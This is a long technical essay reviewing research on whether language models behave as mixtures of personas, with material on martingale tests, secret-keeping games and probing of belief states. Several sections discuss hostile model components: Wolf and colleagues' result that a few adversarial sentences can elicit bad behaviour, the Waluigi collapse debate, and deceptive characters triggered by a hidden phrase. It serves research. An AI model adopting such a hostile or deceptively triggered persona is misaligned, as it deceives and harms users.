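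In *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025) model a network's subagents by logarithmic pooling, which means averaging log-probabilities and rescaling. For probabilities computed from logits, this gives the same result as averaging the logits. They chose this method because the parts of a network can contribute additively to its logits. They compare a mixture to a random dictatorship, in which one member is picked by chance to decide everything. They prove that if a subagent's welfare is the log-probability it assigns to the outcome, any mixture that makes some subagents better off in expectation makes at least one other worse off. A logarithmic pool can make every subagent better off if there are at least three possible outcomes.

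Logarithmic pools are no harder to find than mixtures, however. Lee and colleagues prove that any distribution that gives every outcome a positive probability can be split into any number of distinct subagents, even when some of the subagents are specified beforehand, as long as at least two others are free. The weights are less constrained than in a mixture, too. Let P be the model's distribution, Q a chosen character's and a any weight below 1. The remainder

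R(x) ∝ (P(x) / Q(x)ᵃ)^(1/(1−a))

makes the pool exact whenever every outcome has a positive probability under both P and Q. A villain's weight in a mixture had a ceiling set by the outputs, but in a logarithmic pool it can be 0.99 for any such model. A statement that a network "is 99% villain" in this sense would be empty until someone also specified the other subagents.

### How long a persona lasts

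A persona-mixture claim has to specify how often the author is redrawn, because a claim that leaves this rate open can fit almost any pattern of persistence. The author could stay the same for a whole text, be chosen afresh for every sentence, or be redrawn at some rate in between. Suppose that, in the collection of polite and rude texts, there is a 10% chance after each sentence that the author is redrawn at the original 80 to 20 odds. After one rude sentence, the chance that the next is rude is 0.40, compared with 0.43 when the author is permanent. After a long run of rude sentences, this chance can approach 0.50 with a permanent author but can never exceed 0.46 with a 10% chance of redrawing.

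Li and colleagues could measure switching because they knew both search methods. As the models and training sets grew, mid-solution switches almost disappeared, and the shares of the two methods among successful solutions moved close to the 50:50 split in the training data. With smaller models and training sets, the shares leaned moderately towards depth-first search. A sequence-level mixture therefore described the larger models well and the smallest ones less well.

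Kang and colleagues' formula for human dialogue covers one utterance at a time, so it leaves open whether the same speaker state continues into the next. They report that base models may lose some of a person's internal state over long contexts. They also warn that a short list of traits describes many different people. If a model invents further traits in two separate runs from the same list, the two sets will probably conflict, which Kang and colleagues do not count as an error. The new traits were never in the original context or the activations computed from it, so Kang and colleagues recommend adding them to the text to keep later replies consistent. On this account, persistence depends on what the text contains, and the network need not represent a particular person before the text has described one.

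### Wolf and colleagues' conditions

The theorem in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* shows what added conditions can do for a mixture claim. Wolf and colleagues start with a scoring function that rates every sentence from −1, for very bad behaviour, to +1, for very good. They split the model into an ill-behaved and a well-behaved component and describe the split with three numbers:

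- α is the weight of the ill-behaved component before any prompt.
- β measures how easy the components are to tell apart. When the ill-behaved component writes the text, each new sentence must on average add more than β to the log-odds in its favour, however long the text already is.
- γ is a negative number that measures badness. The ill-behaved component's average score must be γ or lower after every possible prompt.

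Under these conditions, for any small margin ε, there is a prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences after which the model's next sentence has an average score below γ + ε. The argument follows the log-odds. The ill-behaved component begins about log(1/α) behind, and a prompt written in its style gains β per sentence, so it eventually dominates. With α = 0.001, β = 2 and ε = 0.1, six sentences are enough. If training cut α to one in a million, nine sentences would do. Reducing the weight a thousandfold buys only about three and a half sentences of protection, which is why the authors conclude that training which weakens a behaviour without removing it leaves the model open to hostile prompts.

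These conditions rule out many characters. Half of the sentences by the rude author in the first example are polite, so if a rude sentence scores −1 and a polite one +1, that author averages 0. No negative γ fits, so the theorem does not apply. The condition on γ must also hold after every prompt, including a plea to be kind, which excludes a villain who sometimes repents.

The theorem is of little use for a component taken from the decomposition proof. For example, the character who always recites the same 100 tokens starts with a weight of at most one in 2¹⁰⁰. Each token of the recitation doubles that weight, so it reaches one half only at the 99th token, when the text is almost finished. The theorem is informative when log(1/α) is small compared with β. Whether a real model contains a misbehaving component that meets this condition is an empirical question.

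To estimate β and α, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model to show the negative version of a trait, such as agreeableness, and used the original chat model as the well-behaved component. For agreeableness, they estimated β at about 20. Across their experiments with Llama 2 models, they give possible values of 5 to 20 for β and 18 to 30 for log(1/α), which puts α between about 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻¹³. With a margin of 0.1, the formula then requires between two and seven sentences, depending on how these values are paired.

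Wolf and colleagues also gave the chat model increasingly long prompts written by the ill-behaved copy. The chat model's predictions moved towards the copy's, and its behaviour turned bad after about the three sentences their fitted curve suggested. This supports the practical warning about prompts. It is weaker evidence that the chat model contained the fine-tuned copy as a component, because any model that imitates the style of its context would also move towards the copy. They acknowledge that there is no natural way to extract the true components from a model and that their copies are stand-ins. The theorem also doesn't depend on the network's internals, since it would apply equally to a table of probabilities.

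### Four claims, from free to causal

The remaining choice is whether to claim that an internal variable exists and, if so, what it does. Combined with the choice of characters, this gives four increasingly strong claims.

| Claim | What it asserts | What would show it to be false |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The outputs equal some mixture of characters | Nothing |
| Prediction | A few characters, specified in advance, predict new outputs | A simpler rival predicts the new outputs at least as well |
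| Tracking | A state inside the network follows the posterior over those characters | The state stops following the posterior in new texts, for example when rude words appear only in a quotation |
| Cause | That state produces the behaviour | Altering the state leaves the output unchanged, or changes it in ways the posterior does not imply |

Evidence for one claim may not establish the next. The table of rudeness probabilities in the first section predicts perfectly but has no state that stands for the author. If an engineer added a part that calculates the author's posterior but connected it to nothing, the program would track the posterior without using it. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026), which studies how models infer preferences from demonstrations, describes a similar division in research methods. Some studies examine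 only behaviour and others only internals, and the internal studies typically either probe for information or steer the model to find causes. Probing provides evidence about the tracking claim, and steering provides evidence about the causal claim.

Li and colleagues' central equation gives the posterior over reasoning methods after a partial solution. They are unusually explicit that this is a property of the target distribution and not a claim about the circuits the model has learned, so the equation is a description. Their experiments also support a prediction, because the two search methods were known in advance and the trained models reproduced both in about the right proportions.

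Wolf and colleagues' claim falls between description and prediction. It can be false, because α, β and γ constrain the split, but it does not specify the characters. If no prompt of a given length could make a model misbehave, that would rule out every split whose values of α, β and γ imply that one could. Nobody can try every prompt, so in practice the claim is much easier to support than to refute.

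Kang and colleagues follow Andreas in going from the mixture formula to internal speaker states. This takes them from describing the model's outputs to claiming, at least, that its internal states track the speaker. They also propose that post-training makes the "personality" part of the speaker's state largely independent of the conversation, so the Assistant stays much the same whoever is talking to it. This could become a prediction if someone specified the personalities and measured how much each conversation shifted their weights in the mixture.

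Baker and colleagues describe their latent posterior model in stronger terms than their mathematics supports. They write that a transformer "maintains" a posterior over hidden processes and "uses" it to generate text, which would mean that the network tracks the posterior internally and that this internal state causes its output. The formal version equates the network's output with a posterior-weighted average, and it holds exactly only for an idealized network with unlimited data and perfect training on sequences that really are mixtures. The researchers did get useful predictions from the posterior alone, which they used to search for prompts that would elicit a chosen behaviour, without running the network during the search. The results were better than those of a standard gradient-based method in some settings and worse in others. The sequences came from simple artificial processes, so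 the result is only weak evidence about personas in a model trained on human writing.

*R²A* (2026) is harder to place. Zhang, You and colleagues divide a model's behaviour into selecting a persona state and then acting it out. They call this a functional decomposition and do not require separate modules for the two steps, but they also assume that a persona description in the prompt affects the output only through the persona state. That would be a causal claim if they said where in the network to find the state, but they don't. Their training method instead uses visible behaviour as a proxy, such as whether the model asks for missing information or answers at once. Because they don't limit what the state may contain, it could be a copy of the prompt's persona description, and the assumption would then be true of every model.

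*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* identifies a candidate state. The researchers computed a vector for each of three personas by averaging a model's hidden state over three prompts of 128 statements each. They then expressed the hidden state during a new prompt as a combination of these vectors, with weights that summed to one, and interpreted the weights as the model's belief over personas. As the statements accumulated, the weight on the correct persona rose to an average of 0.96. This rise is consistent with a posterior, but also with many other quantities that grow with the evidence. The researchers could compute the exact posterior for the paper's artificial tasks, but a pretrained model has no known prior over personas, so they could not check directly whether 0.96 was correct.

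## Tests that use only what the model says

Anyone who can sample text from a model can test the claim that its output is a mixture of specified characters. If one character is a villain, he must appear often enough to fit the claim, and his answers must be consistent with one another. His probability must not rise or fall on average as the model writes, and details that the text has not settled should vary when regenerated. Other mechanisms can produce most of these patterns too, so failing a test is usually stronger evidence against a mixture than passing is for one.

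### A minimum rate for the villain

The decomposition proof required that aQ(x) ≤ P(x) for every text x. If the character Q and the weight a are fixed in advance, the model must therefore show any behavior of the character at least a times as often as the character does. Suppose a villain has weight 0.05 and answers yes to each of ten incriminating questions with probability 0.9, independently. He answers yes to all ten with probability 0.9¹⁰ = 0.349, so the model must do the same in at least 0.05 × 0.349 = 1.7% of conversations. If the model is a mixture that includes this villain at that weight, the chance of seeing no such conversation in 171 attempts is below 5%.

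All ten questions have to come in one conversation, because the mixture picks a character once per text. Using ten questions also makes the test stricter. A model that answers yes to each question independently 30% of the time easily passes a one-question test, because a mixture that includes the villain only has to answer yes at least 4.5% of the time. But that model answers yes to all ten questions only about six times in a million, which is too rare for a mixture that includes this villain.

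Passing the test is weak evidence of a villain, because a single character who independently says yes to each question 67% of the time will give ten yeses 1.8% of the time. The test also depends on how the villain behaves under questioning. In the discussion below *The Waluigi Effect (mega-post)*, Nardo suggested that training leaves only deceptive hostile characters, each of which behaves well until a particular phrase triggers it. Such a villain sets no minimum for conversations without the phrase, so nobody can test for him this way until someone specifies the phrase.

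### Answers that go together

Suppose a harmful character has weight 0.2 and gives harmful answers 90% of the time, while a harmless one has weight 0.8 and gives them 1% of the time. The model then gives a harmful answer 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.01 = 18.8% of the time. It answers both of two questions harmfully in 0.2 × 0.81 + 0.8 × 0.0001 = 16.2% of conversations. If the answers were independent, the figure would be 0.188², or 3.5%.

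The obvious rival explanation is copying, since a model with only one character could give a harmful answer because its own earlier harmful answer is in the context. If it copies only its latest answer, the correlation between two answers weakens as they get farther apart. The copier in this table gives a harmful answer 86.2% of the time after a harmful one and 3.2% after a harmless one.

| Model | One given answer harmful | First and second both harmful | First and tenth both harmful |
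|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture with a permanent character | 18.8% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Copies its latest answer | 18.8% | 16.2% | 6.4% |
| Independent answers | 18.8% | 3.5% | 3.5% |

A model that copies from all its earlier answers equally, like the jar that gains a ticket after each draw, can keep the dependence between answers constant however far apart they are. Ruling out this kind of copying requires an intervention.

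A researcher can sample the answers separately by letting the model write an opening, then continuing the conversation from it twice with a different question each time. Neither continuation contains the other's answer, so the model can't copy it. If the openings fully reveal the character, both answers will be harmful for 16.2% of openings. If harmful answers go together only because the model copies them, the figure will be 3.5%. A low figure is ambiguous because a mixture also gives 3.5% when the openings reveal nothing about the character. The openings must also be free of harmful answers, or the model could copy those.

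The other option is to edit the history. The edit has to separate the wording from what it implies about the speaker, because both accounts predict more harm after a harmful answer is simply inserted. If the harmful words appear in a quotation that the speaker condemns, they are poor evidence of a harmful speaker, but a model that copies words may still repeat them. If the inserted answer is harmful in a different way, on another subject and in other words, a mixture still predicts more harm, whereas word-for-word copying does not. A general tendency to continue with the same kind of text would pass all of these checks, and in the outputs it may look exactly like inferring a character.

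### Whether the hostile character must win

Nardo calls a well-behaved character a Luigi and its hostile opposite a Waluigi, and argued that chatbots eventually collapse into Waluigis. As evidence, Nardo pointed to published conversations in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot turned rude and never turned polite again. The obstacle to this argument was the martingale property, under which a character's probability stays constant on average while the model writes.

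A commenter answered with an example in which Luigi always outputs A, Waluigi outputs A or B with equal probability, and each has a weight of one half. B is certain to appear eventually if the character is Waluigi, but never appears if it is Luigi. The chance of ever seeing a B is therefore 50%, so collapse is not inevitable.

On average, each new token leaves Waluigi's probability unchanged. The first token is A with probability 0.75, which lowers Waluigi's probability to 1/3, and B with probability 0.25, which raises it to 1. The average is 0.75 × 1/3 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.5, the same as before the token. Each A doubles the odds in favour of Luigi, so after ten of them Waluigi's probability is 1/1025.

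Another commenter restored the collapse by limiting the model's memory. If the model uses only the last ten tokens, and Waluigi outputs only B after his first B, his probability can never fall below 1/1025. Every token then has at least a 1 in 2,050 chance of being the B that reveals him, and the chance of collapse over 10,000 tokens exceeds 99%. Waluigi's expected probability after the next token also no longer equals his current probability. After ten As, it is about 1.5 times as high.

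The result depends heavily on both assumptions. If Waluigi keeps choosing between A and B at random, he will eventually output ten As in a row. The last B then drops out of memory and Luigi returns. This takes about 2,046 tokens on average, almost the same as the wait for a B, so in the long run the model spends about half its time as each character. With a memory of 100 tokens instead of ten, the average wait for a B after a run of As is about 2.5 × 10³⁰ tokens.

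A more secretive Waluigi appears much sooner than that. If he outputs B only one time in 1,000, 1,000 As in memory reduce his probability only to 0.27, and the next token still has a 1 in 3,700 chance of being a B. So limited memory makes collapse likely in practice only if polite text is weak evidence against the hostile character.

Nardo accepted the arithmetic and agreed that these transitions "aren't inevitable". He added that a model can also get stuck in other ways, such as repeating one word forever. The discussion did not establish how often real chatbots collapse. One participant thought Waluigis appeared sooner than limited memory could explain. Another had never seen one appear and suspected the short examples were cherry-picked.

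### What can drift

Changes in weights calculated from the mixture formula average to zero, whatever the model and the characters, so these weights cannot fail a test for drift. Only a quantity that researchers measure separately can drift, such as the model's own answer when asked how likely the speaker is to be hostile, a second model's rating of the conversation, or a reading from the activations.

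The choice of event also matters. The probability that the tenth token will be B must stay the same on average from one step to the next, but the probability that the next token will be B can drift because it refers to a new event each time. In the version where Waluigi repeats B forever, and with unlimited memory, the average chance of a B is 25% for the first token, 37.5% for the second and close to 50% later on, even though the model is an exact mixture throughout and Waluigi's average probability stays constant. Drift in next-answer probabilities therefore counts against a mixture only if each character is supposed to answer at a constant rate.

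### Martingale tests on real models

In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) tested whether in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its prompt, is consistent with Bayesian prediction. They gave the model a list of outcomes, such as 50 tosses of a biased coin, and had it generate more. For a Bayesian predictor that treats the tosses as interchangeable, the average probability of heads must be the same at every later position. They tested this form of the martingale property and also checked whether the dependence between generated tosses weakened with distance, as it does for the copier in the table.

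Over 25 generated tosses, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor. GPT-4 was the main exception. Over 100 tosses, more models fell outside that range. When the data were numbers from a bell curve, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly deviated. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on invented patient records written in words. Falck and colleagues called the drift "introspective hallucinations" because the predictions changed on average although the model had received only its own output. They concluded that in-context learning in these models is not Bayesian.

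They also recognised that small lapses add up over a long run. A model that strays from the task at one step in a hundred has a 63% chance of straying at least once in 100 steps, so they focused on short runs. The models, which also included Llama 2, Mistral 7B and GPT-3, are now several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) extended the criticism to models that stand in for survey respondents.

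Later work makes the failure look less decisive, because a small early drift can occur even in a network trained to be Bayesian. *Position* (2025) ran a similar check on prior-fitted networks, which are trained specifically to make Bayesian predictions. The spread of their predictions shrank slightly over the first few steps and then settled.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They instructed Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, one answer per line, and calculated the probability of each option at every step. On average, the probabilities shifted over about the first five answers and then stabilised. Putting five separately sampled answers in the prompt removed most of the drift, and so did fine-tuning the model to make its early predictions match its later ones.

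Kim and colleagues' accuracy figures fit poorly with their suggestion that the model has a coherent belief that it does not reach immediately. On a set of common-sense questions, the model was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the answers from the long unseeded runs were right. The instruction to keep answering evidently changed the answers, so the stable probabilities may be specific to that unusual task. Kim and colleagues also stress that the martingale property is necessary but not sufficient for Bayesian inference. For example, a model that answers once and then repeats that answer forever has the property exactly.

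Chlon, Khamis and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian in Expectation, Not Realization*, accept that language models are not exactly Bayesian, since reordering the same examples changes their predictions, and measure how much this deviation worsens those predictions. After 256 examples with two possible symbols, Qwen2.5-7B's log loss was 0.020 bits per symbol higher than the ideal Bayesian predictor's. This is equivalent to giving the next symbol about 1.4% less probability than the ideal predictor does. For the 14-billion-parameter version, the difference was 0.011 bits. Both figures use predictions blended with 1% of a uniform guess, which prevents very large penalties.

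The researchers also compared the models' predictions with those of a method that predicts the frequencies seen so far. The models' predictions were closer to the Bayesian ones than to this method's, especially after only a few examples, when the method gives zero probability to any symbol it has not yet seen. With more examples, the Bayesian and frequency-based predictions converge, so the comparison becomes less informative. Even a perfect match with the Bayesian predictions would not show that a model has a posterior over hidden processes, because the program that counts heads and divides also makes exactly Bayesian predictions.

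None of these experiments involved personas, and a model could mishandle a long list of coin tosses but still be good at inferring who is speaking. To run the same test on characters, a researcher would need questions that each character answers at a known, constant rate, but few people have claimed that real personas behave so regularly.

### Twenty questions

The twenty-questions example from Shanahan and colleagues is also a test that needs only a way to regenerate an answer. After some yes-or-no questions, the user asks the chatbot to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply. The chatbot sometimes names a different object, which could not happen if it had chosen one at the start and reported it honestly. Shanahan and colleagues argue by analogy that the chatbot does not commit to one character either.

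*Demystifying the oracle* (2026) turns the game into a web application for students. It compares the chatbot's game to physicist John Wheeler's "surprise version", in which there is no object at the start and one gradually emerges from the questions.

Suppose eight objects are equally likely and each answer rules out half of those remaining. After two answers, two objects are left, so two regenerated replies will name different objects half the time. After a third answer, they will always agree. Variation between replies shows that the text had not yet fixed a single object. A mixture of players who each chose an object at the start could still produce this variation, because the transcript is consistent with several of those players and each regeneration samples from them. The network also need not represent the candidates, since it may work out a suitable object only when asked for one.

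Getting the same reply every time would be just as hard to interpret. One object might be far more probable than the rest, or the software might always pick the most probable token. Shanahan and colleagues note that a chatbot could also record its choice in a hidden monologue, or in code in the visible text. Regenerating the reply would then give the same object, even though the network was no different.

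Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, derived a numerical prediction from a similar game. They asked 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10. In separate conversations, they asked whether it was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, 200 times for each number. The ten probabilities of a yes must add up to 1 if the model has picked a number and answers honestly, or if it accurately imitates a range of honest players without picking a number in advance.

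For 11 of the models the sum was below 0.05, so they answered no to almost every number. That counts against both a mixture of honest players and a single secret number. Two models came within 0.1 of the right total, Llama 3.1 8B with 0.98 and the August 2024 version of GPT-4o with 1.085. GPT-4o's result appears to be a coincidence, because its sum was 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and 0.08 when it was 1 to 20. In the original range, it said yes to 7 about 60% of the time.

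Huang and colleagues also played a longer game in which the model had to compare its secret object with others by weight, length and similar properties. GPT-4o contradicted itself after about 75 questions on average, and it reached 250 questions without a contradiction in only 13.5% of games. Huang and colleagues attribute the contradictions to the lack of a stored object. But when they told the model its object and gave it the correct rankings, it contradicted itself in 72.5% of games. Most of the contradictions therefore need another explanation, such as mistakes in comparing objects.

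*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) offers a proof that a chatbot without private memory cannot keep a secret consistently. Suppose two secret words both fit the conversation so far, and the next question requires a different answer for each. The chatbot's reply depends only on the conversation, which is the same in both cases, so it cannot be right for both words.

To test whether a chatbot had settled on a secret word in Hangman, researchers split a game into branches. In one branch, they asked for the word. In each of the others, they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the visible letters. To pass, the chatbot had to confirm the word it had revealed and reject all the others. Some chatbots failed by confirming several words, some by confirming only a different word, and some by rejecting every word. Standard chatbots failed whatever their size,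 and so did systems that retrieve notes from earlier conversations. Adding a private working memory that the system updated at each turn restored consistency. Models that reason before replying often choose a word in their hidden reasoning, but standard chat interfaces discard that text between turns.

The proof assumes that the chatbot could have chosen either word. A program that always picks "apple" can play consistently with no memory, because the secret is part of the program. This limits the comparison between secret objects and personas. If post-training makes the Assistant polite in every conversation, its politeness survives regeneration even though the model chose nothing when the conversation began. Regeneration is informative about traits that the training and the prompt leave open, such as the home town of an invented speaker. Kang and colleagues expect separate runs to disagree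 on these traits.

### Persona effects on new questions

If a persona governs many different texts, its effect on some questions should help predict its effect on others. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with pairs of prompts that differed in one attribute, such as a high or low tolerance for risk. The study measured how much the change shifted the log-odds between two possible answers. It covered 57 attributes, with questions about opinions, decisions and social judgments. It used seven pairs of models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, each pair made up of a base model and a version with further training.

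Much of the pattern survived this training. Multiplying all of a base model's persona effects by a single number predicted the trained model's effects with 64% to 79% less squared error than predicting no effect. The researchers then fitted a separate multiplier for each combination of attribute and task on 181 questions and tested the predictions on 45 new ones. This improved the estimate in six of the seven pairs, but by at most 3.1 percentage points, in OLMo-3. Only the improvements in OLMo-3 and Qwen2.5 passed the strictest statistical test.

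The attributes behaved fairly consistently across tasks. In OLMo-3, training strengthened 157 of the 171 combinations but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. In most pairs, one adjustment for each attribute and one for each task captured most of the improvement. The new questions came from the same three kinds of task as the old ones, so the results are evidence about unseen questions more than about unfamiliar tasks.

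The fitted patterns did not carry over well to other models. After one overall adjustment for strength, multipliers borrowed from another pair predicted worse than a single shared multiplier in 40 of 42 cases. This doesn't count against a persona-mixture claim about one model, since different models may have different characters. The effect of rewording the prompt is harder to reconcile with such a claim. In all six trained models tested this way, refitting the pattern after rewording the prompt gave better predictions than reusing the old one. Changing the examples or country often harmed predictions less.

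If "comfortable with risk" selects a character, a paraphrase should select much the same one. If the behaviour doesn't generalise to the paraphrase, a defender of personas could reply that the new wording also changed the perspective from which the model answered, and so suggested a different speaker. That may be right, but defenders then have to specify in advance which changes of wording matter. Otherwise the persona explanation would fit the results whether or not the behaviour generalised.

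### What the outputs leave open

Sampling can miss rare behaviour. If 10,000 conversations contain no hostile reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, at 95% confidence. A reply that needs a special trigger may never appear, however many ordinary conversations someone samples.

Someone who knew the exact probability of every possible text, including texts with triggers, could determine whether a given list of characters fits, how long each character lasts and whether the answers are consistent with one another. But they could not tell whether the network tracks the villain's probability, or what would happen if an engineer changed part of the network. The two programs for polite and rude text had identical outputs but differed in both respects.

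## Looking for a persona posterior in the activations

Researchers have to look inside a network, usually with a probe, to find out which of the two programs for polite and rude text it resembles. In small artificial settings, probes have recovered an ideal observer's probabilities from a network's activations almost perfectly. It is much harder to show that a network represents these probabilities as a posterior over particular characters, because many other internal summaries contain the same information.

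### Fitting a probe to a posterior

A researcher first defines the personas and computes the ideal posterior over them for each of many texts. The researcher then fits a probe to predict that posterior from the network's activations, and tests the probe on texts that contain a new kind of evidence.

The new evidence matters because, in the collection of polite and rude texts, the posterior depends only on how many sentences of each kind have appeared, so a probe that merely registers insults would fit it well. Suppose the rude author also mentions boats in 30% of sentences and the polite author in 3%, whatever the tone. A mention of boats then multiplies the odds on the rude author by ten, while a polite tone roughly halves them. A polite opening sentence about boats therefore raises the probability of the rude author from 0.20 to 0.56. If a probe fitted only to texts without boats gives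 a higher reading for this sentence, the network has linked both cues to one variable.

Computing the ideal posterior requires knowing how probable each persona makes each text. These probabilities are easy to know for invented data, but nobody knows them for a model trained on the internet. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) describes a substitute for them in the game of twenty questions. For each object, the researchers instruct the model to answer as though it had chosen that object, and record the probabilities it assigns to "Yes" and "No". These can be used in Bayes' rule. The same could be done with personas, but the result would depend on how well the model plays a character on request, and the researchers would still need each persona's prior probability.

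The texts must also include cases where the persona is uncertain, because if every prompt names its persona, the posterior is always close to 0 or 1. *How Well Do Large Language Models Capture Human Personality?* (Bhattacharyya, Singla and colleagues, 2026) compared a model's activations under prompts that state the persona. In a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters, the average distance between the activations for two personas fell from 14.38 when the prompts gave only age and gender to 9.79 when they added education, decision style and background. However, this distance does not measure the probability of either persona.

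### The Mess3 triangle

The clearest results come from data with a known hidden structure. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer on strings of the letters A, B and C from a process called Mess3. Mess3 is a hidden Markov model, which moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each step. It has three states, each favouring a different letter. Under the settings in *Structure and Scale in Simplicial Sequence Modelling* (2026), the process stays in its current state with probability 0.9 and moves to each of the others with probability 0.05. It then emits the new state's favoured letter with probability 0.85 and each of the other letters with probability 0.075.

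An ideal observer knows these rules but cannot see the state, so it keeps a probability for each of the three states. These probabilities make up the belief state. After each letter, the observer allows for a possible move between states and then applies Bayes' rule.

| Letters so far | State A | State B | State C | Chance that the next letter is A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
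| A | 0.850 | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.674 |
| A, A | 0.975 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.756 |
| A, B | 0.355 | 0.593 | 0.052 | 0.348 |
| B, A | 0.593 | 0.355 | 0.052 | 0.504 |

Because the three probabilities add up to 1, each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty in one of the three possibilities. Each new letter maps the triangle onto a smaller, distorted copy of itself, shifted towards one corner. Repeating this produces a fractal of copies within copies. The theory therefore predicts this pattern before anyone trains a network.

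Shai and colleagues looked for this pattern in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They recorded the 64 numbers at the final layer for every possible input. They then used linear regression to predict the ideal belief state b from these activations a, fitting a matrix W and constants c so that b ≈ Wa + c. The fitted points reproduced the fractal, with a mean squared error of about 0.0004.

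The researchers also checked that the fit was not an artefact. The pattern was absent at the start of training and emerged gradually. A regression fitted to 20% of the inputs worked about as well on the other 80%. When they shuffled the belief states among the texts, the regression put every text near the centre of the triangle, so a linear map could not produce the fractal from activations that did not contain it.

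However, Mess3 alone does not show that the network represents more than its next-letter prediction. The probability that the next letter is A is always 0.114 + 0.659 × P(state A), and the same formula applies to B and C, so the belief state can be calculated from the three next-letter probabilities.

The researchers therefore used another process, called Random-Random-XOR. It emits two random bits, then a third that is 0 if the first two match and 1 if they differ, and repeats. The second bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the first bit was, but the first bit is needed to predict the third. The process has 36 belief states, many of which give the same prediction for the next bit.

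In the trained network, distances between the represented belief states closely matched the ideal distances, with an R² (the share of variation a fit explains) of 0.95. Distances between next-bit predictions matched much less well, with an R² of 0.31. So the network kept distinctions that it would need only later. No single layer contained all of these distinctions in linear form, but the layers' combined activations did.

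A Mess3 state lasts ten steps on average, whereas the author in a sequence-level mixture stays the same for the whole sequence. Shai and colleagues suggest that the users in a language model's training data resemble such fixed sources, so the model would have to infer both which user is writing and that user's current state. Their experiments did not include fixed sources.

### Permanent sources and bundles of traits

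*Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* comes closer to finding a mixture of authors, in experiments separate from its persona test. Small transformers learned from sequences of die rolls, and each sequence came from one biased die picked at random. The paper defines a vector for each die as the average activations in long sequences from that die minus the overall average. After a shorter sequence, the part of the activations that depended on the die was close to a weighted average of these vectors, with weights that approximated the exact posterior over the dice.

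With dice that were not in the training set, the same network could predict rolls from the frequencies of the numbers rolled so far. It held these frequencies in a part of the activation space nearly perpendicular to the part that held its posterior over familiar dice. This second part developed only if the training set contained enough different dice. A single network can therefore contain both a posterior over familiar sources and something like the counter that stores the numbers of heads and tosses. If language models are similar, a probe fitted to familiar personas could fail on a new character that the model imitates well.

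The activations no longer settled around one vector per source when the researchers hid a string of brackets at random positions among meaningless symbols. In that case, no short summary of the text was enough to predict what came next. It is an open question whether a human speaker is more like a die or more like the hidden brackets.

A persona also binds several traits together. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on five parallel hidden processes that jointly determined each token. Representing every combination of the processes' states would take 242 dimensions, while representing each process separately would take ten. Linear regression recovered the belief state for each process, but the researchers note that this "leaves open" whether the network represents the processes jointly or separately. They then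 found that eleven dimensions captured 95% of the variation in the activations, so the network was representing the processes separately.

The same applies to traits. Five traits with three levels each make 243 possible characters, but a network could track the five traits separately without any posterior over the 243 characters. It could not then represent the belief that the speaker is either rude and fond of boats or polite and indifferent to them, because that belief links the two traits. When the researchers added noise that made beliefs about the five processes depend on one another, the networks still began by tracking the processes separately. They added further dimensions only later in training, and only if the noise was strong enough.

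*Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) extended this to two sources that respond to each other, as the speakers in a dialogue do. Linear probes recovered the belief state for each source with an R² of at least 0.992. The paper also proves that any process that produces pairs of symbols can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so this description, like the mixture formula, is always available. The probe result is still informative, because the network could have failed to track the two particular agents that generated the data.

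### When no list of characters is enough

Nearly all the belief states so far were probability distributions over a finite list of states. Riechers, Elliott and Shai (2025), in *Neural networks leverage nominally quantum and post-quantum representations*, trained ordinary neural networks on sequences that no such list can describe exactly. One of their processes, Bloch Walk, has four tokens. A machine with a single qubit, the smallest unit of quantum memory, can generate it, but no hidden Markov model with a finite number of states can. The ideal observer's belief state for this process is a point in a disc.

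The networks were classical, but their activations are continuous, so they can represent a point in a disc as easily as a point in a triangle. The researchers fitted a linear map from activations to belief states and compared the angles between pairs of states with the theoretical ones. The R² was between 0.99 and 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.56 for a classical approximation based on the last three tokens. They found a similar gap for another process, Moon, which even a finite quantum memory cannot generate.

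A disc has no corners, so no finite set of pure states can be mixed to produce all the others. The mixture formula still applies to the outputs, with a separate component for each text, but a probe for a few named characters could at best approximate the network's state. The researchers compared the disc with only one kind of classical approximation, and a longer list of states might have fitted better. Still, the result undermines the assumption that a network's uncertainty must be divided among a few definite characters. Human text might also require states of this kind, though these experiments do not test that.

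### What a good fit leaves open

A search for a persona posterior is guaranteed some success in any good predictor. Like the program that counts coin tosses, a perfect recurrent network, which reads text one token at a time, must store everything about the past that helps predict the future. Shai and colleagues (2024) note that the implication for transformers is "much less obvious". A transformer can reread its context, so it can postpone some of the computation.

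A linear probe can recover the posterior perfectly from the table that lists only the chance of a rude sentence, even though that table has no separate variable for the author. The chance of a rude sentence equals 0.02 + 0.48 × P(rude author), so subtracting 0.02 from an entry and dividing by 0.48 gives the posterior. For example, the entry 0.434 gives 0.86, the correct value.

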